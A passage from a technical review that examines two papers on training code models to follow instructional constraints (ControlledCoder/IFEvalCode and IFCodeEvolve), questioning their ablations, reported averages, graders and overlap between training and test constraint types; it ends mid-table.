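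The baseline may have been a model with little practice in answering requests. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, which had further training as an assistant. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues link to the base model, though they link to the chat or instruct version for several other model families. If the link is right, almost any set of questions and good answers might have improved the baseline. Wei and colleagues found that training models of that kind on maths problems alone raised their scores on text constraints by several points.

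Yang and colleagues use the same name for the model that generated the data and the model they trained, so it's hard to tell whether both were the same version. The Instruct version is better suited to writing questions on request. If they used it to generate the data and then trained the base version, part of the gain came from copying a better-trained version of the same model.

The IFEvalCode paper also describes the training data in two ways. In one passage, the model trains on IFEvalCode-Instruct alone. In another, nearly identical passage, the data also include Magicoder-Instruct, a general code-generation dataset. The second passage gives the trained model's size as 32B, but the sentence just before it gives 7B, so this part of the text may be left over from an earlier draft. If the training data did include Magicoder-Instruct, the gain can't be credited to the constraint data alone.

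The remaining settings are fairly standard, with three passes over the data, batches of 1,024 examples and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which excludes long programs.

### The ablation

Yang and colleagues added the parts of the data one at a time and measured both scores after each step to see what each part contributed. Changes in brackets are relative to the row above.

| Training data | Adherence (%) | Correctness (%) |
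|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 29.9 |
| Forward | 26.4 (+5.7) | 34.5 (+4.6) |
| Forward and backward | 30.4 (+4.0) | 38.2 (+3.7) |
| Both, second round | 34.2 (+3.8) | 40.3 (+2.1) |
| Both, third round | 33.2 (−1.0) | 40.5 (+0.2) |

Taken at face value, the scores show that both kinds of data helped, and that a second round helped again but a third didn't. Yang and colleagues report no error bars, so the errors have to be estimated from the size of the suite. It has 810 English questions, so one point is about eight questions and each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of a little over 2 points if the errors are independent, though the true figure is probably somewhat smaller because every run used the same questions. By that measure, the forward gain is fairly secure, the backward and second-round gains are each less than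 two standard errors, and the drop in the third round could easily be chance.

The backward step also makes the training set both larger and more varied, so more forward data might have helped as much. Separating the effects of size and variety would take a run on backward data alone, or one that replaced the backward examples with the same number of new forward ones.

The final score of 34.2 comes from the second round. If Yang and colleagues stopped there because the third round did worse on IFEvalCode, they used the test to choose the model, which tends to inflate the score slightly.

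### Two averages for one model

The main English results also list an average adherence of 34.2 for ControlledCoder, but its separate scores for the eight languages average 28.6. This discrepancy remains in the third version of the paper. The baseline's stated average of 20.7 matches its eight scores.

Weighting can't explain the difference between 28.6 and 34.2, because each language has between 100 and 105 questions. A small misprint can't explain it either, because the eight scores would have to total 45 points more to average 34.2. If only one score were wrong, it would have to be off by all 45 points.

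The suite also has a Chinese version of every question, and there the averages agree with the per-language scores. This gives three readings of the gain:

| Reading | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, stated average | 20.7 | 34.2 | 13.5 | 65% |
| English, recomputed average | 20.7 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 38% |
| Chinese | 22.0 | 28.6 | 6.6 | 30% |

Even the smallest of these gains is about three standard errors, so the model did improve on IFEvalCode. The gain on single constraints is smaller. Questions in the suite have five constraints on average. If those constraints are independent, a rise from 20.7% to 28.6% corresponds to a rise from about 73% to 78% in the pass rate on single constraints, and a rise to 34.2% would bring that rate to 81%.

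The lower English figure, 28.6, is probably the right one, because it rests on eight separate numbers and matches the Chinese result. The main evidence for 34.2 is that the ablation has the same value, but someone may have copied it from one table to the other. If 28.6 is right, the ablation's score of 30.4 before the second round also needs explaining, since it is already higher. The ablation scores may come from a different training run, but they have no per-language breakdown to check this against.

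The English results contain other apparent copying errors. The baseline, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, has the same scores as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in all eight programming languages. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini also share one set of scores. Qwen and Llama's shared scores average 29.9 for correctness and 20.7 for adherence. In the Chinese results, Qwen scored 29.6 and 22.0, while Llama scored 25.9 and 17.7. The shared English scores therefore look more like Qwen's, and the baseline is probably about right.

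A smaller oddity is that ControlledCoder's Python correctness on the Chinese questions, 54.8%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 105. Answering 57 correctly would give 54.3%, and 58 would give 55.2%. Every other model's Python score on those questions does match a whole number. An average over several runs could produce 54.8%, but Yang and colleagues describe scoring a single attempt per question.

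The test seems repeatable, at least for one model. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of evaluations hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, includes Yang and colleagues' suite. In a February 2026 run there, GPT-4o-mini scored 22.0% for adherence, compared with 21.2% in the original results. The run didn't include ControlledCoder, so it can't confirm the results reported for that model.

### Better at constraints, or better at coding?

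Training also raised correctness from 29.9% to 40.3% in the ablation's second round, a relative gain of 35%. If adherence rose by 65%, it improved much more than correctness, which would suggest that the model learned something about constraints in particular. If it rose by 38%, the two scores improved by almost the same proportion. In Chinese, adherence rose by 30% and correctness by 42%.

Both scores would rise if training did nothing but make more answers usable. Suppose, hypothetically, that the graders can extract a program from only 70% of the baseline's answers, and that 30% of those programs meet all their constraints. Adherence would be 21%. If training made every answer usable and changed nothing else, adherence would rise to 30%, and correctness would rise in the same proportion. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require the model to follow constraints any better.

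The separate languages fit this explanation only in part. These are the Chinese results, as changes in points from the baseline:

| Language | Adherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Python | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Java | +5.0 | +11.9 |
| C++ | +5.0 | +15.0 |
| C# | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| TypeScript | +6.0 | +23.0 |
| JavaScript | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| PHP | +8.0 | +4.0 |
| Shell | +17.0 | +28.0 |

Shell gained most on both scores and accounts for almost a third of the total gain in adherence, while C# hardly changed on either. More usable answers would make the two scores move together, roughly as they did in these two languages. But PHP gained more in adherence than in correctness, and TypeScript gained 23 points in correctness but only 6 in adherence. With about 100 questions per language, differences of a few points mean little, though TypeScript's 17-point gap is too large to dismiss.

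The low adherence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, may come from its reasoning, so it is not clear evidence against the idea that better coding brings better adherence. DeepSeek-R1 was the most often correct in Chinese, at 43.1%, but its adherence was 18.8%, below the untrained Qwen baseline. In Qwen3, a later family of models from Alibaba, adherence fell with reasoning in all eight models. Qwen3-32B, for example, can answer directly or reason at length first. With reasoning, its correctness rose from 27.3% to 33.1%, but its adherence fell from 23.7% to 5.7%.

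Some check functions may read the whole response, so that a banned word or extra lines in the reasoning count against the code. This seems a more likely cause of the drop in adherence than the model failing to follow most of its constraints, because the same model solves more problems when it reasons. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the drop, and this explanation is a guess. If it's right, the adherence score depends heavily on how a model presents its answer, and fine-tuning on clean, short answers would raise it even if the training questions contained no constraints.

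A model's compliant answers may not be its correct ones. Yang and colleagues draw Venn diagrams of the overlap for each programming language and note that only a small fraction of examples are both correct and compliant in Chinese and in English. But their results tables list the two scores separately, with no joint score for each model, so readers can't tell whether ControlledCoder's extra compliant answers worked. The Inspect Evals run did report a joint score. GPT-4o-mini passed both checks on just 8.9% of questions, so about three-fifths of its compliant answers didn't work.

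### How close the training data are to the test

It remains unclear whether the gain would carry over to other constraints. Yang and colleagues don't list the pool of constraint types in their text or state that they kept it separate from the types in the benchmark. Backward generation doesn't use a pool, so it may reproduce the benchmark's types unintentionally. The test and training questions also have similar sources, since annotators wrote the test questions from code and documents that the team had collected from websites, and the training questions start from web pages. In describing the training data, Yang and colleagues don't mention removing questions that resemble those in the test.

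In the Chinese results, ControlledCoder, a 32-billion-parameter model, had the highest adherence at 28.6%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 24.7%. It may have beaten GPT-4.1 because it had learned to follow constraints well, or because its training data shared the test's constraint types and typical wording. The second effect appeared in the text experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, where a model gained 40 points on the suite that matched its training data and almost nothing elsewhere. Testing ControlledCoder on a suite built by another group would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes such a test.

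Yang and colleagues promise to release the training data and code, which would let others compare the constraint types directly and easily test whether the constraints mattered. Every backward example began as an ordinary question with a working answer, and the constraints came later. Someone could therefore train one model on the original questions and another on the constrained versions, with the same code as the answers. If both models improved equally on IFEvalCode, the constraints in the backward data would have contributed nothing. Forward examples would need a little more care, because removing their constraints sometimes leaves answers that look odd for the question, such as a word counter that avoids `Counter` for no visible reason.

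## Training on a growing library of constraint types

Huang and colleagues, from Yale University and ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, tested the other training method for code, IFCodeEvolve, in a harder way. They trained several models on constrained problems they created, then tested them on two suites built by others, IFEvalCode and CodeIF. After three rounds of training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's prompt-level score rose from 28.0% to 61.4% on the Python part of IFEvalCode and from 7.2% to 30.1% on the Python part of CodeIF.

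Between rounds, the method also merges some of the constraint types in its library and tightens others, so that they stay difficult as the model improves. But most of the gain came in the first round, before the library had changed.

### How the method builds a problem

The method starts with 1,565 Python problems that have solutions and functional tests. Of these, 958 are basic exercises from MBPP, 519 are easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 88 are ClassEval problems, which require writing whole classes. The starting library has 27 constraint types: nine on variables and data structures, six on libraries and language features, five on control flow, four on functions and types, and three on comments and length.

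Each problem then goes through a cycle:

1. A search program draws three constraint types from the library, favouring those that the model under training tends to fail.
2. Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model that acts as the generator, chooses one of the three, fills in its parameters and rewrites the current solution to obey it.
3. A script runs the rewritten solution through the functional tests and through the checkers for every constraint so far. The new constraint stays only if everything passes.
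4. The model under training attempts the problem several times. If it does well, the problem goes back to step 1 for another constraint. Otherwise the problem is finished and joins the training set.

The rewritten solution is called a witness because its existence proves that the task can be solved. This proof matters because constraints often conflict. For example, a rule about how to name variables makes little sense alongside a ban on intermediate variables, and a model that invents five constraints at once can easily produce such a pair.

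The proof is only as reliable as the checkers. The generator's instructions list "exactly one list comprehension" and "no `for` loops" as an example of an impossible pair, since a list comprehension (a one-line expression that builds a list) contains the word `for`. Yet one of the finished problems requires a list comprehension and bans `for` loops. Its witness passed, presumably because Python's syntax tree stores the two constructs as different kinds of node. A programmer could reasonably read the request either way.

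### One problem, two added constraints

Another of the published problems gives a list of names and marks, and asks for the name with the highest total, along with that total. An ordinary solution would be:

```python
def max_aggregate(stdata):
    totals = {}
    for name, mark in stdata:
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + mark
    return max(totals.items(), key=lambda pair: pair[1])
```

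Suppose the search draws a ban on certain built-in functions, a naming convention and a minimum number of comments. The instructions tell Seed-1.6 to prefer constraints and parameters that force a change in the current code, so it would probably choose the ban and fill in `max`. In the witness, a loop replaces the last line:

```python
    best = None
    for name, total in totals.items():
        if best is None or total > best[1]:
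            best = (name, total)
    return best
```

If the model under training copes with this, the problem goes round again. The second constraint requires a list comprehension, and the witness changes once more:

```python
def max_aggregate(stdata):
    names = {name for name, mark in stdata}
    totals = [(name, sum(m for n, m in stdata if n == name))
              for name in names]
    best = None
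    for name, total in totals:
        if best is None or total > best[1]:
            best = (name, total)
    return best
```

The published problem adds no constraints after these two. The earlier steps here are a reconstruction, and the last program is a variant of the printed solution. It's slower than the original because it rereads the whole list for every name, but the tests and checkers don't measure speed.

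Finally, a language model rewords the constraints of each finished problem and sometimes merges several into one sentence. This should make the trained model less likely to rely on fixed phrases, though Huang and colleagues don't report a training run without the rewording.

### The selection formula

The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It explores a branching set of choices and keeps count of which ones led to a win. Here each choice is a constraint type, and a win means that the model under training failed the resulting problem. The value of adding a given type at a given point is

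$$Q = \frac{W + \alpha P}{N + \alpha} + U$$

N is the number of times the search has tried this type after the same earlier constraints, and W is the number of those tries that were wins. P is the type's win rate over the whole search. The constant α is 10, which has the same effect as adding ten tries at the overall win rate and keeps one lucky win from dominating the fraction.

The last term is a bonus for types that the search has rarely tried:

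$$U = \eta \ \text{ if } N = 0, \qquad U = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_s}{N}} \ \text{ if } N > 0$$

where N_s is how often the search has visited this point and η is 0.5. Suppose it has visited the point after "exactly one `while` loop" 20 times, and these are the candidates for the next constraint:

| Constraint type | N | W | P | Fraction | Bonus | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function takes exactly N parameters | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
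| Include a `match` statement | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| No `for` loops | 10 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Names follow a convention | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

For the first row, the fraction is (2 + 10 × 0.40)/(2 + 10) = 0.50 and the bonus is 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 2) = 0.61. The search then draws types at random, with probability proportional to e^Q. If these were the only four types, a single draw would pick the first 36% of the time and the last 18%.

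The search only mildly prefers hard types. By the fraction alone, the parameter count is over four times as promising as the naming convention, but the search is only twice as likely to draw it. The generator then chooses from the three types drawn, which weakens the preference further. The bonus is also a little odd, because at this point it is larger for a type the search has tried twice than for one it has never tried.

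Under the rule for a win, a problem counts as hard if at least one of the model's attempts fails the functional tests and at least one breaks a constraint. If the model always writes working code but ignores the ban on `max` every time, the problem doesn't count as hard and goes back for another constraint. The finished problems should be ones where both correctness and constraints cause trouble, and many should be ones the model sometimes solves, as GRPO requires.

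### Retraining and changing the library

When a round of problems is complete, the model trains on them with GRPO and the reward described earlier. The next round uses the retrained model to determine when a problem is hard enough. With Seed-Coder-8B, an open code model from ByteDance, three rounds produced 4,241 problems. A large share have four to nine constraints, a range that includes IFEvalCode's average of five but falls short of CodeIF's average of about 13.

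The library changes between rounds in two ways. The first is merging pairs of types that are harder together than separately. If the win rate when one type immediately follows another is more than 0.1 above each type's own rate, a merged type is added to the library. For example, two types with rates of 0.30 and 0.25 would need a rate above 0.40 as a pair. One merged type sets both the number of conditionals and the number of loops.

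The other way is to tighten the three types with the lowest win rates. A language model reads answers that satisfied the old type and proposes a stricter version, which all those answers must fail. The new version can add at most one requirement and must come with two example programs that satisfy it. In one case, the model tightened a rule about naming conventions by also requiring variable names to contain a digit.

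That example is harder to satisfy, but few programmers would ask for it. The combinations the search finds can be more instructive. One published case requires recursion and fixes the number of parameters. A recursive function often passes its running total as an extra parameter, so fixing the number of parameters may force a different design.

### Results on two outside suites

These are the prompt-level scores after each round, in percent. The last column gives the share of IFEvalCode answers that met every constraint and passed the functional tests.

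| Model | Round | IFEvalCode | CodeIF | IFEvalCode, tests passed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Before | 28.0 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| | 1 | 58.6 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| | 2 | 59.0 | 28.4 | 25.2 |
| | 3 | 61.4 | 30.1 | 25.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Before | 46.7 | 15.2 | 29.0 |
| | 1 | 55.7 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| | 2 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 32.9 |
| | 3 | 61.0 | 33.3 | 31.4 |

Almost all the IFEvalCode scores correspond to whole numbers out of 210, so the Python part apparently has 105 questions, each in English and Chinese. CodeIF has 348 Python tasks. At these sizes, each score has a standard error of about 1 to 3.5 points, or somewhat more on IFEvalCode because each question appears twice. The overall gains of 14 to 33 points are much larger than the standard error, but most of the changes after round 1 are not.

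All the training problems in round 1 came from the 27 original constraint types. That round accounted for 91% of Qwen's total gain on IFEvalCode and 80% of its total gain on CodeIF. For Seed-Coder-8B, the shares were 63% and 76%.

Huang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same problems with a reward for the functional tests alone, so part of the gain could come from better coding or cleaner output. Neither seems to explain most of it. Cleaner output can only help with answers that the grader couldn't read before. On IFEvalCode, the untrained Qwen model met 68.4% of constraints on average, so at most 31.6% of its answers could have been unreadable. Making all of those readable, with no other change, would have raised the prompt-level score from 28.0% to about 41% (28.0/0.684), well short of the actual 61%. On CodeIF, the same calculation gives 12%, against an actual 30%.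 The case is weaker for Seed-Coder-8B on IFEvalCode, where the calculation gives 58% and the actual score is 61%.

Better coding probably doesn't explain the rise in compliance, because few of the newly compliant answers work. After training, Seed-Coder-8B met every constraint on 30 more of the 210 questions, but the number on which it also passed the tests rose by only five, from 61 to 66. Huang and colleagues attribute this small rise to the model's stronger baseline, which left less room for improvement, but that isn't convincing because 71% of questions were unsolved before training. Qwen improved more on this measure, by 22 questions, but that is still far fewer than the 70 additional questions on which it met every constraint.

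This doesn't necessarily mean that training made the code worse. The paper gives no separate functional scores for the trained models, but in the original IFEvalCode results, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about 42% of the Python questions. If training left that rate unchanged, and working answers were as likely as other answers to meet the constraints, about 26% of answers (42% × 61%) would both work and meet the constraints. The actual figure was 25.7%. The scores are therefore consistent with a model that learned to follow constraints and became no better or worse at solving the problems, although a small change either way is hard to rule out.

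### Larger models

Huang and colleagues also trained three other models on the 4,241 problems they had built with Seed-Coder-8B:

| Model | IFEvalCode before | After | CodeIF before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 23.8 | 43.3 | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.9 | 65.7 | 13.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.6 | 71.0 | 25.0 | 41.5 |

Every model improved by at least 12 points on both suites, so the problems are useful beyond the model that helped select them. Huang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong", but Seed-Coder-8B only helped decide which problems were hard, while the much stronger Seed-1.6 wrote them.

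They also claim that the trained 32B model matches leading proprietary models. On IFEvalCode, it scored 71.0%, below all six proprietary models they tested, which scored between 72.4% (Seed-1.6) and 85.7% (GPT-5.2). On CodeIF, it beat four of the six, including Gemini 3 Pro at 40.2%, but was far behind Claude 4.5 Opus at 55.8% and GPT-5.2 at 66.7%.

Some of the CodeIF comparisons look unreliable as well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, met every constraint on 33.6% of tasks but only 59% of constraints on average. On the remaining tasks, it must therefore have met about 38% of constraints, which is strangely low for a model that met roughly 90% on the hardest problems in IFCodeBench. Perhaps many of its answers were cut off or missing and got no credit. If so, the scores for the reasoning models in the comparison may be too low.

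### Why the IFEvalCode scores are so much higher

In the original IFEvalCode results, no model's average adherence was much above a third. Here, GPT-5.2 reached 86%, and even a trained 7B model reached 61%. Part of the difference comes from newer models and from training, but untrained models that appear in both papers differ too:

| Model | Yang and colleagues, eight languages (English) | Yang and colleagues, Python | Huang and colleagues, Python |
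|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 6.3 | 13.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.9 | 28.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.7 | 33.8 | 57.6 |

The middle column averages the English and Chinese scores. Models do much worse on IFEvalCode's C++, C# and Java questions, so restricting the suite to Python explains nearly all of the gap for the 7B model. For the 32B model, it explains 13 of the 37 points, leaving 24 unexplained.

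Huang and colleagues graded the code with a language model, which they don't name, instead of the single check function per question that Yang and colleagues run. They gave the model the question, the constraints and the code, and asked for a yes or no on each constraint. This let them calculate a constraint-level score, which the check functions can't provide.

The judge doesn't seem lenient enough in general to explain the remaining gap. When Huang and colleagues scored the same IFCodeBench answers with both a judge and their own checkers, the judge's prompt-level scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were only about two or three points higher. The original check functions may be unusually strict or may reject some valid answers, which would fit the very low adherence scores that some reasoning models got from them.

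Part of the gap in scores could also come from testing different versions of the models. Huang and colleagues tested the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, while the links in the IFEvalCode paper point to the base versions. But both papers appear to have used the Instruct version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and its scores still differ by ten points. For that model, the difference must come from the grading, the prompt or the sampling of answers.

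Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly because they come from different graders, even though both groups trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. ControlledCoder scored 38% to 39% on the Python questions under the original check functions, and the version trained with IFCodeEvolve scored 71% under a judge. Running both models through both graders would show which is better, but neither group reports doing so.

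### Did changing the library help?

Huang and colleagues say that tightening the constraint types "effectively forces the actor to generalize" (the actor is the model being trained). It is reasonable to worry that a model will learn to fit templates if the list of types never changes.

They did run the right comparison, a version of the method in which the library stayed fixed. Two other versions replaced the search with random choice and stopped updating the model that decides when a problem is hard. Prompt-level scores were:

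| Version | Qwen, IFEvalCode | Qwen, CodeIF | Seed-Coder, IFEvalCode | Seed-Coder, CodeIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.4 | 26.7 | 61.0 | 33.3 |
| Random choice of types | 59.5 | 29.9 | 59.0 | 29.0 |
| Model not updated between rounds | 61.4 | 30.1 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| Fixed library | 60.0 | 31.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |

The Qwen rows appear to contain a mistake. This comparison gives the full method 26.7% on CodeIF, but the main results give it 30.1%. The run without model updates has the same constraint-level and prompt-level scores that the main results give for the full method. Someone may have swapped or copied some numbers.

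Whichever Qwen figure is right, the fixed library did better than the full method on CodeIF and slightly worse on IFEvalCode. For Seed-Coder-8B, the fixed library did marginally better on IFEvalCode but almost five points worse on CodeIF. The CodeIF difference for Seed-Coder-8B is the best evidence for changing the library, but it's less than two standard errors, and Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Choosing types at random did about as well as the tree search, which isn't surprising because the search is only mildly biased toward hard types.

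The new types also offer limited practice in anything new, because they add no new categories of constraint. A merged type combines two existing requirements in one sentence, and a tightened type adds a condition to an existing rule. Either may help with harder versions of the same constraints, but a model could practise ever stricter naming rules without learning anything about line length, which none of the 27 original types covers.

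Even so, the gains on the two outside suites show that training on a few dozen types, with working code as part of the reward, helped on another team's tasks and wording. But several of the original types closely resemble types in CodeIF, so the scores alone can't show how much the model improved on constraints it had never practised. The paper's overlap check found no 13-word sequence in common between the training problems and either suite. That makes copied questions unlikely, but it is little help in detecting shared constraint types.

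### The part played by a stronger model

Seed-1.6 wrote a working solution for every training problem, but the smaller models are unlikely to have improved by copying those solutions, because GRPO trains a model only on its own attempts. On CodeIF, the trained Qwen 7B model also outscored Seed-1.6, 30.1% to 20.4%, although the missing answers mentioned above may affect that comparison.

The generator's quality still mattered a lot. Huang and colleagues repeated the process with two other generators:

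| Generator | Qwen, IFEvalCode | Qwen, CodeIF | Seed-Coder, IFEvalCode | Seed-Coder, CodeIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.0 | 7.2 | 46.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.6 | 16.7 | 58.6 | 21.0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 61.4 | 30.1 | 61.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.4 | 31.6 | 63.3 | 31.0 |

The two reasoning models, Seed-1.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, gave similar results, while Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason before answering, gave much smaller gains on CodeIF. A weaker generator will more often fail to write a valid witness, and each failure removes a constraint, so the training set from Qwen2.5-72B may have been smaller or easier. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues don't give the size or difficulty of each set.

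The choice of generator made far more difference than whether the library was fixed or evolving. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with Seed-1.6 as the generator raised Qwen's score on CodeIF by 13 points. Anyone reproducing the method would probably do better to focus on good problems with valid solutions than on the tree search or the evolving library.

### What IFCodeBench can measure

Huang and colleagues drew IFCodeBench's 530 problems from the same process that built the training data. Each problem's constraints had to lead to a usefully different solution. In one problem, for example, the solution replaces a table of intermediate results with a direct product. Constraints that merely turned a `for` loop into a clumsier `while` loop would not have qualified.

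The published IFCodeBench results cover only models without this training, so they don't show whether the training worked. A high score for a trained model would also be hard to interpret, because the test problems come from the same 1,565 source problems, library and generator as the training data. The paper doesn't state that the 530 test problems were kept out of training. Even if they were, a gain would mostly show that the model could handle new combinations of familiar constraints.

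The suite is more useful for comparing untrained models and for testing graders, because its human-reviewed problems come with both functional tests and checkers. On problems with one to three constraints, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a prompt-level score of 26.4% under both the checkers and the judge, but its constraint-level score was 50% under the checkers and 65% under the judge. On problems with seven or more constraints, Seed-OSS-36B, an open ByteDance model, met every constraint 64% of the time according to the checkers and 79% according to the judge. Huang and colleagues describe the two methods as closely aligned, which holds for most models, but a 15-point gap is about as large as some of the training gains they report from a judge alone.

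## How much the training sets and the test suites share

CodeIF has 50 constraint types, and the library that IFCodeEvolve starts from has 27. Of CodeIF's 50 types, 22 match a type in that library, 22 closely resemble one, and six do neither. So although a different team built CodeIF, most of its constraint types match or resemble ones that Huang and colleagues used to train their models. The same comparison isn't possible for ControlledCoder, because Yang and colleagues only outline their constraint types.

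### Items, types and checkers

A training set can contain the test items themselves, such as `digit_sum` with the same three constraints, so a model may simply recall the answer. Researchers usually look for this contamination by splitting both sets of problems into short, overlapping runs of words and counting the matches. Huang and colleagues found no matches with 13-word runs. With five-word runs, the overlap was 2.1% to 6.1%, depending on the test suite and on which model had helped select the problems.

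The training set can also contain the same constraint types as the test suite, attached to new problems. A screen for shared 13-word sequences detects almost none of this overlap. "Your code should define a variable named total" has eight words, so a training set could copy that template from CodeIF exactly and still pass. The low overlap in five-word sequences is a little more informative, but it mostly confirms that a language model had reworded the constraints. For example, "It is forbidden to use the built-in 'max' function" and "don't call `max`" share almost no wording but impose the same constraint.

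Finally, training and test can share a family of checkers. Suppose the constraint is "exactly one if-else statement" and the model writes this:

```python
def sign(n):
    if n > 0:
        return 1
    elif n < 0:
        return -1
    else:
        return 0
```

Most programmers would count an `if`/`elif`/`else` chain as one statement. The checker that Huang and colleagues print counts it as two, because it counts `If` nodes in the syntax tree and Python stores `elif` as a second `If` inside the first. It therefore rejects the chain when the constraint allows only one `if` statement. SWE-IF has a related constraint on the number of branches, for which Zhong and colleagues count `if`, `elif` and `else` separately, making three. A model trained against Huang and colleagues' checker may learn to avoid `elif`, which would raise its score only on suites with a similar checker.

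On this point, IFCodeEvolve had a more demanding test than ControlledCoder, because a language model, not the training checkers, graded both outside suites.

Researchers screen for items that appear in both the training set and the test suite because a short script can find them and it's widely agreed that a model shouldn't train on the answers. Screening for shared constraint types is harder. Someone has to compare two lists and judge the borderline cases, and there's no agreed threshold at which the overlap becomes a problem.

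Using another team's test suite doesn't rule out overlap. The number of short, checkable constraints on a program is limited, so two teams that each list a few dozen will both think of loops, variable names and banned libraries. Huang and colleagues also credit CodeIF for the idea of storing constraints as templates with parameters, and their prompt for the model under training opens with the same sentence as CodeIF's. Their constraint library includes `switch` statements and interfaces, which are odd entries in a Python-only list because Python has neither keyword (its nearest equivalent to `switch` is `match`). They make more sense in CodeIF, which also covers Java, C++ and Go, so the library was probably adapted in part from CodeIF's list.

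### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on test data, which is malpractice, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests to choose training data. The second is legitimate, but it distorts comparisons because one model may have had far more practice than another. On benchmarks of general knowledge and school maths, newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same task-specific training before the test.

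Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that the rankings agreed much better when every model was trained on each benchmark's training data before being tested on it.

The overlap between training and test constraints matters for the claim that a trained 32B model matches leading proprietary models on code constraints. The 32B model was trained on thousands of problems with constraints like those in the test. We don't know whether the proprietary models had similar training, because their developers rarely publish such details. Giving several open models the same training would allow a fairer comparison between them. It wouldn't show whether the gains transfer to other constraints, because every model would have been trained on constraints like those in the test.

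Developers commonly train models on a benchmark's constraint types, often openly. The Allen Institute built some of the original training data for TÜLU 3 around IFEval's constraint types. This may partly explain why TÜLU-3-8B-DPO scored much higher on IFEval than on IFBench even before Pyatkin and colleagues trained it further.

### Matching the lists

These are the 27 types in the starting library of Huang and colleagues, in shortened form:

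| Group | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Variables and data structures | Variable with a given name; no intermediate variables; naming convention; global variable with a given name; initial value; name length; name prefix; name suffix; data structure required or banned |
| Control flow | Number of loops; no loops of a given kind; number of `if` statements; `switch` or `match` statement; recursion |
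| Functions and types | Class or interface with a given name; type annotations; function with a given name; number of parameters |
| Libraries and language features | Library required or banned; no imports at all; banned functions; required functions; language feature, such as a list comprehension, required or banned; number of uses of such a feature |
| Comments and length | Number of comment lines; language of the comments; number of lines of code |

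In the comparison with CodeIF, a test requirement counts as "same" if one of these training types, with an allowed parameter, makes the same requirement. It counts as "close" if a training type deals with the same feature of the code but in a different place or the opposite direction, or covers only part of the requirement. Anything else is "absent".

The three constraints on `digit_sum` illustrate all three labels. "Exactly one `while` loop" is the same as a training type. "No recursion" is only close, because the library has a constraint that requires recursion but none that forbids it. A limit on line length is absent from the library.

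The list of test types comes from Yan and colleagues. The labels are a judgement based on comparing the two lists, and neither paper contains them.

| CodeIF category | Same | Close | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (11) | 2: programming language; total lines | 6: use global variables; avoid global variables; parameters per function; lines per function; use a keyword; avoid a keyword | 3: line length; number of functions; number of classes |
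| Structural control (10) | 9: use or avoid a data structure, `for`, `while` and `if`; use `switch` | 1: avoid `switch` | None |
| Variable (9) | 4: named variable; naming convention; named global variable; initial value | 3: named enumeration; type of a variable; named variable must not be global | 2: variable must be a constant; variable must not be a constant |
| Function (3) | 2: named function; banned functions | 1: naming convention | None |
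| Interface (2) | 1: named interface | 1: naming convention | None |
| Class (2) | 1: named class | 1: naming convention | None |
| File (4) | 3: required libraries; banned libraries; a function from a given library | None | 1: package name |
| Combination (9) | None | 9: all, such as a named class with given methods | None |
| Total (50) | 22 | 22 | 6 |

A few of these classifications are debatable. The programming language counts as "same" only because every training problem asks for Python; it isn't one of the 27 types. "Avoid `if`" matches only if the generator ever set the number of `if` statements to zero. The library's "required functions" are nominally built-ins, although one training problem requires `Counter` from Python's `collections` module. A stricter reader might put all three under "close", which would leave 19 under "same". The combination types are the least certain. Each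 contains something from the library, such as a class name, but two also require a package, which isn't in the library.

Much less information is available for IFEvalCode. Yang and colleagues name five clusters of constraints that are hard for models, with a few examples of each. By the same rule, camelCase names, list comprehensions and the number of lines match types in IFCodeEvolve's library. A ban on recursion and the placement of comments are close matches. The library has no types for abbreviated names, reusing variables or avoiding O(n²) algorithms. The percentage of overlap can't be calculated from these examples because they don't show how often each constraint occurs in the suite.

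The library overlaps less with SWE-IF. Zhong and colleagues sort their 30 constraint types into coding style (9), logic (9), documentation (6), error handling (4) and libraries (2). They print one full example from each category:

| SWE-IF constraint | Nearest type in IFCodeEvolve's library | Label |
|---|---|---|
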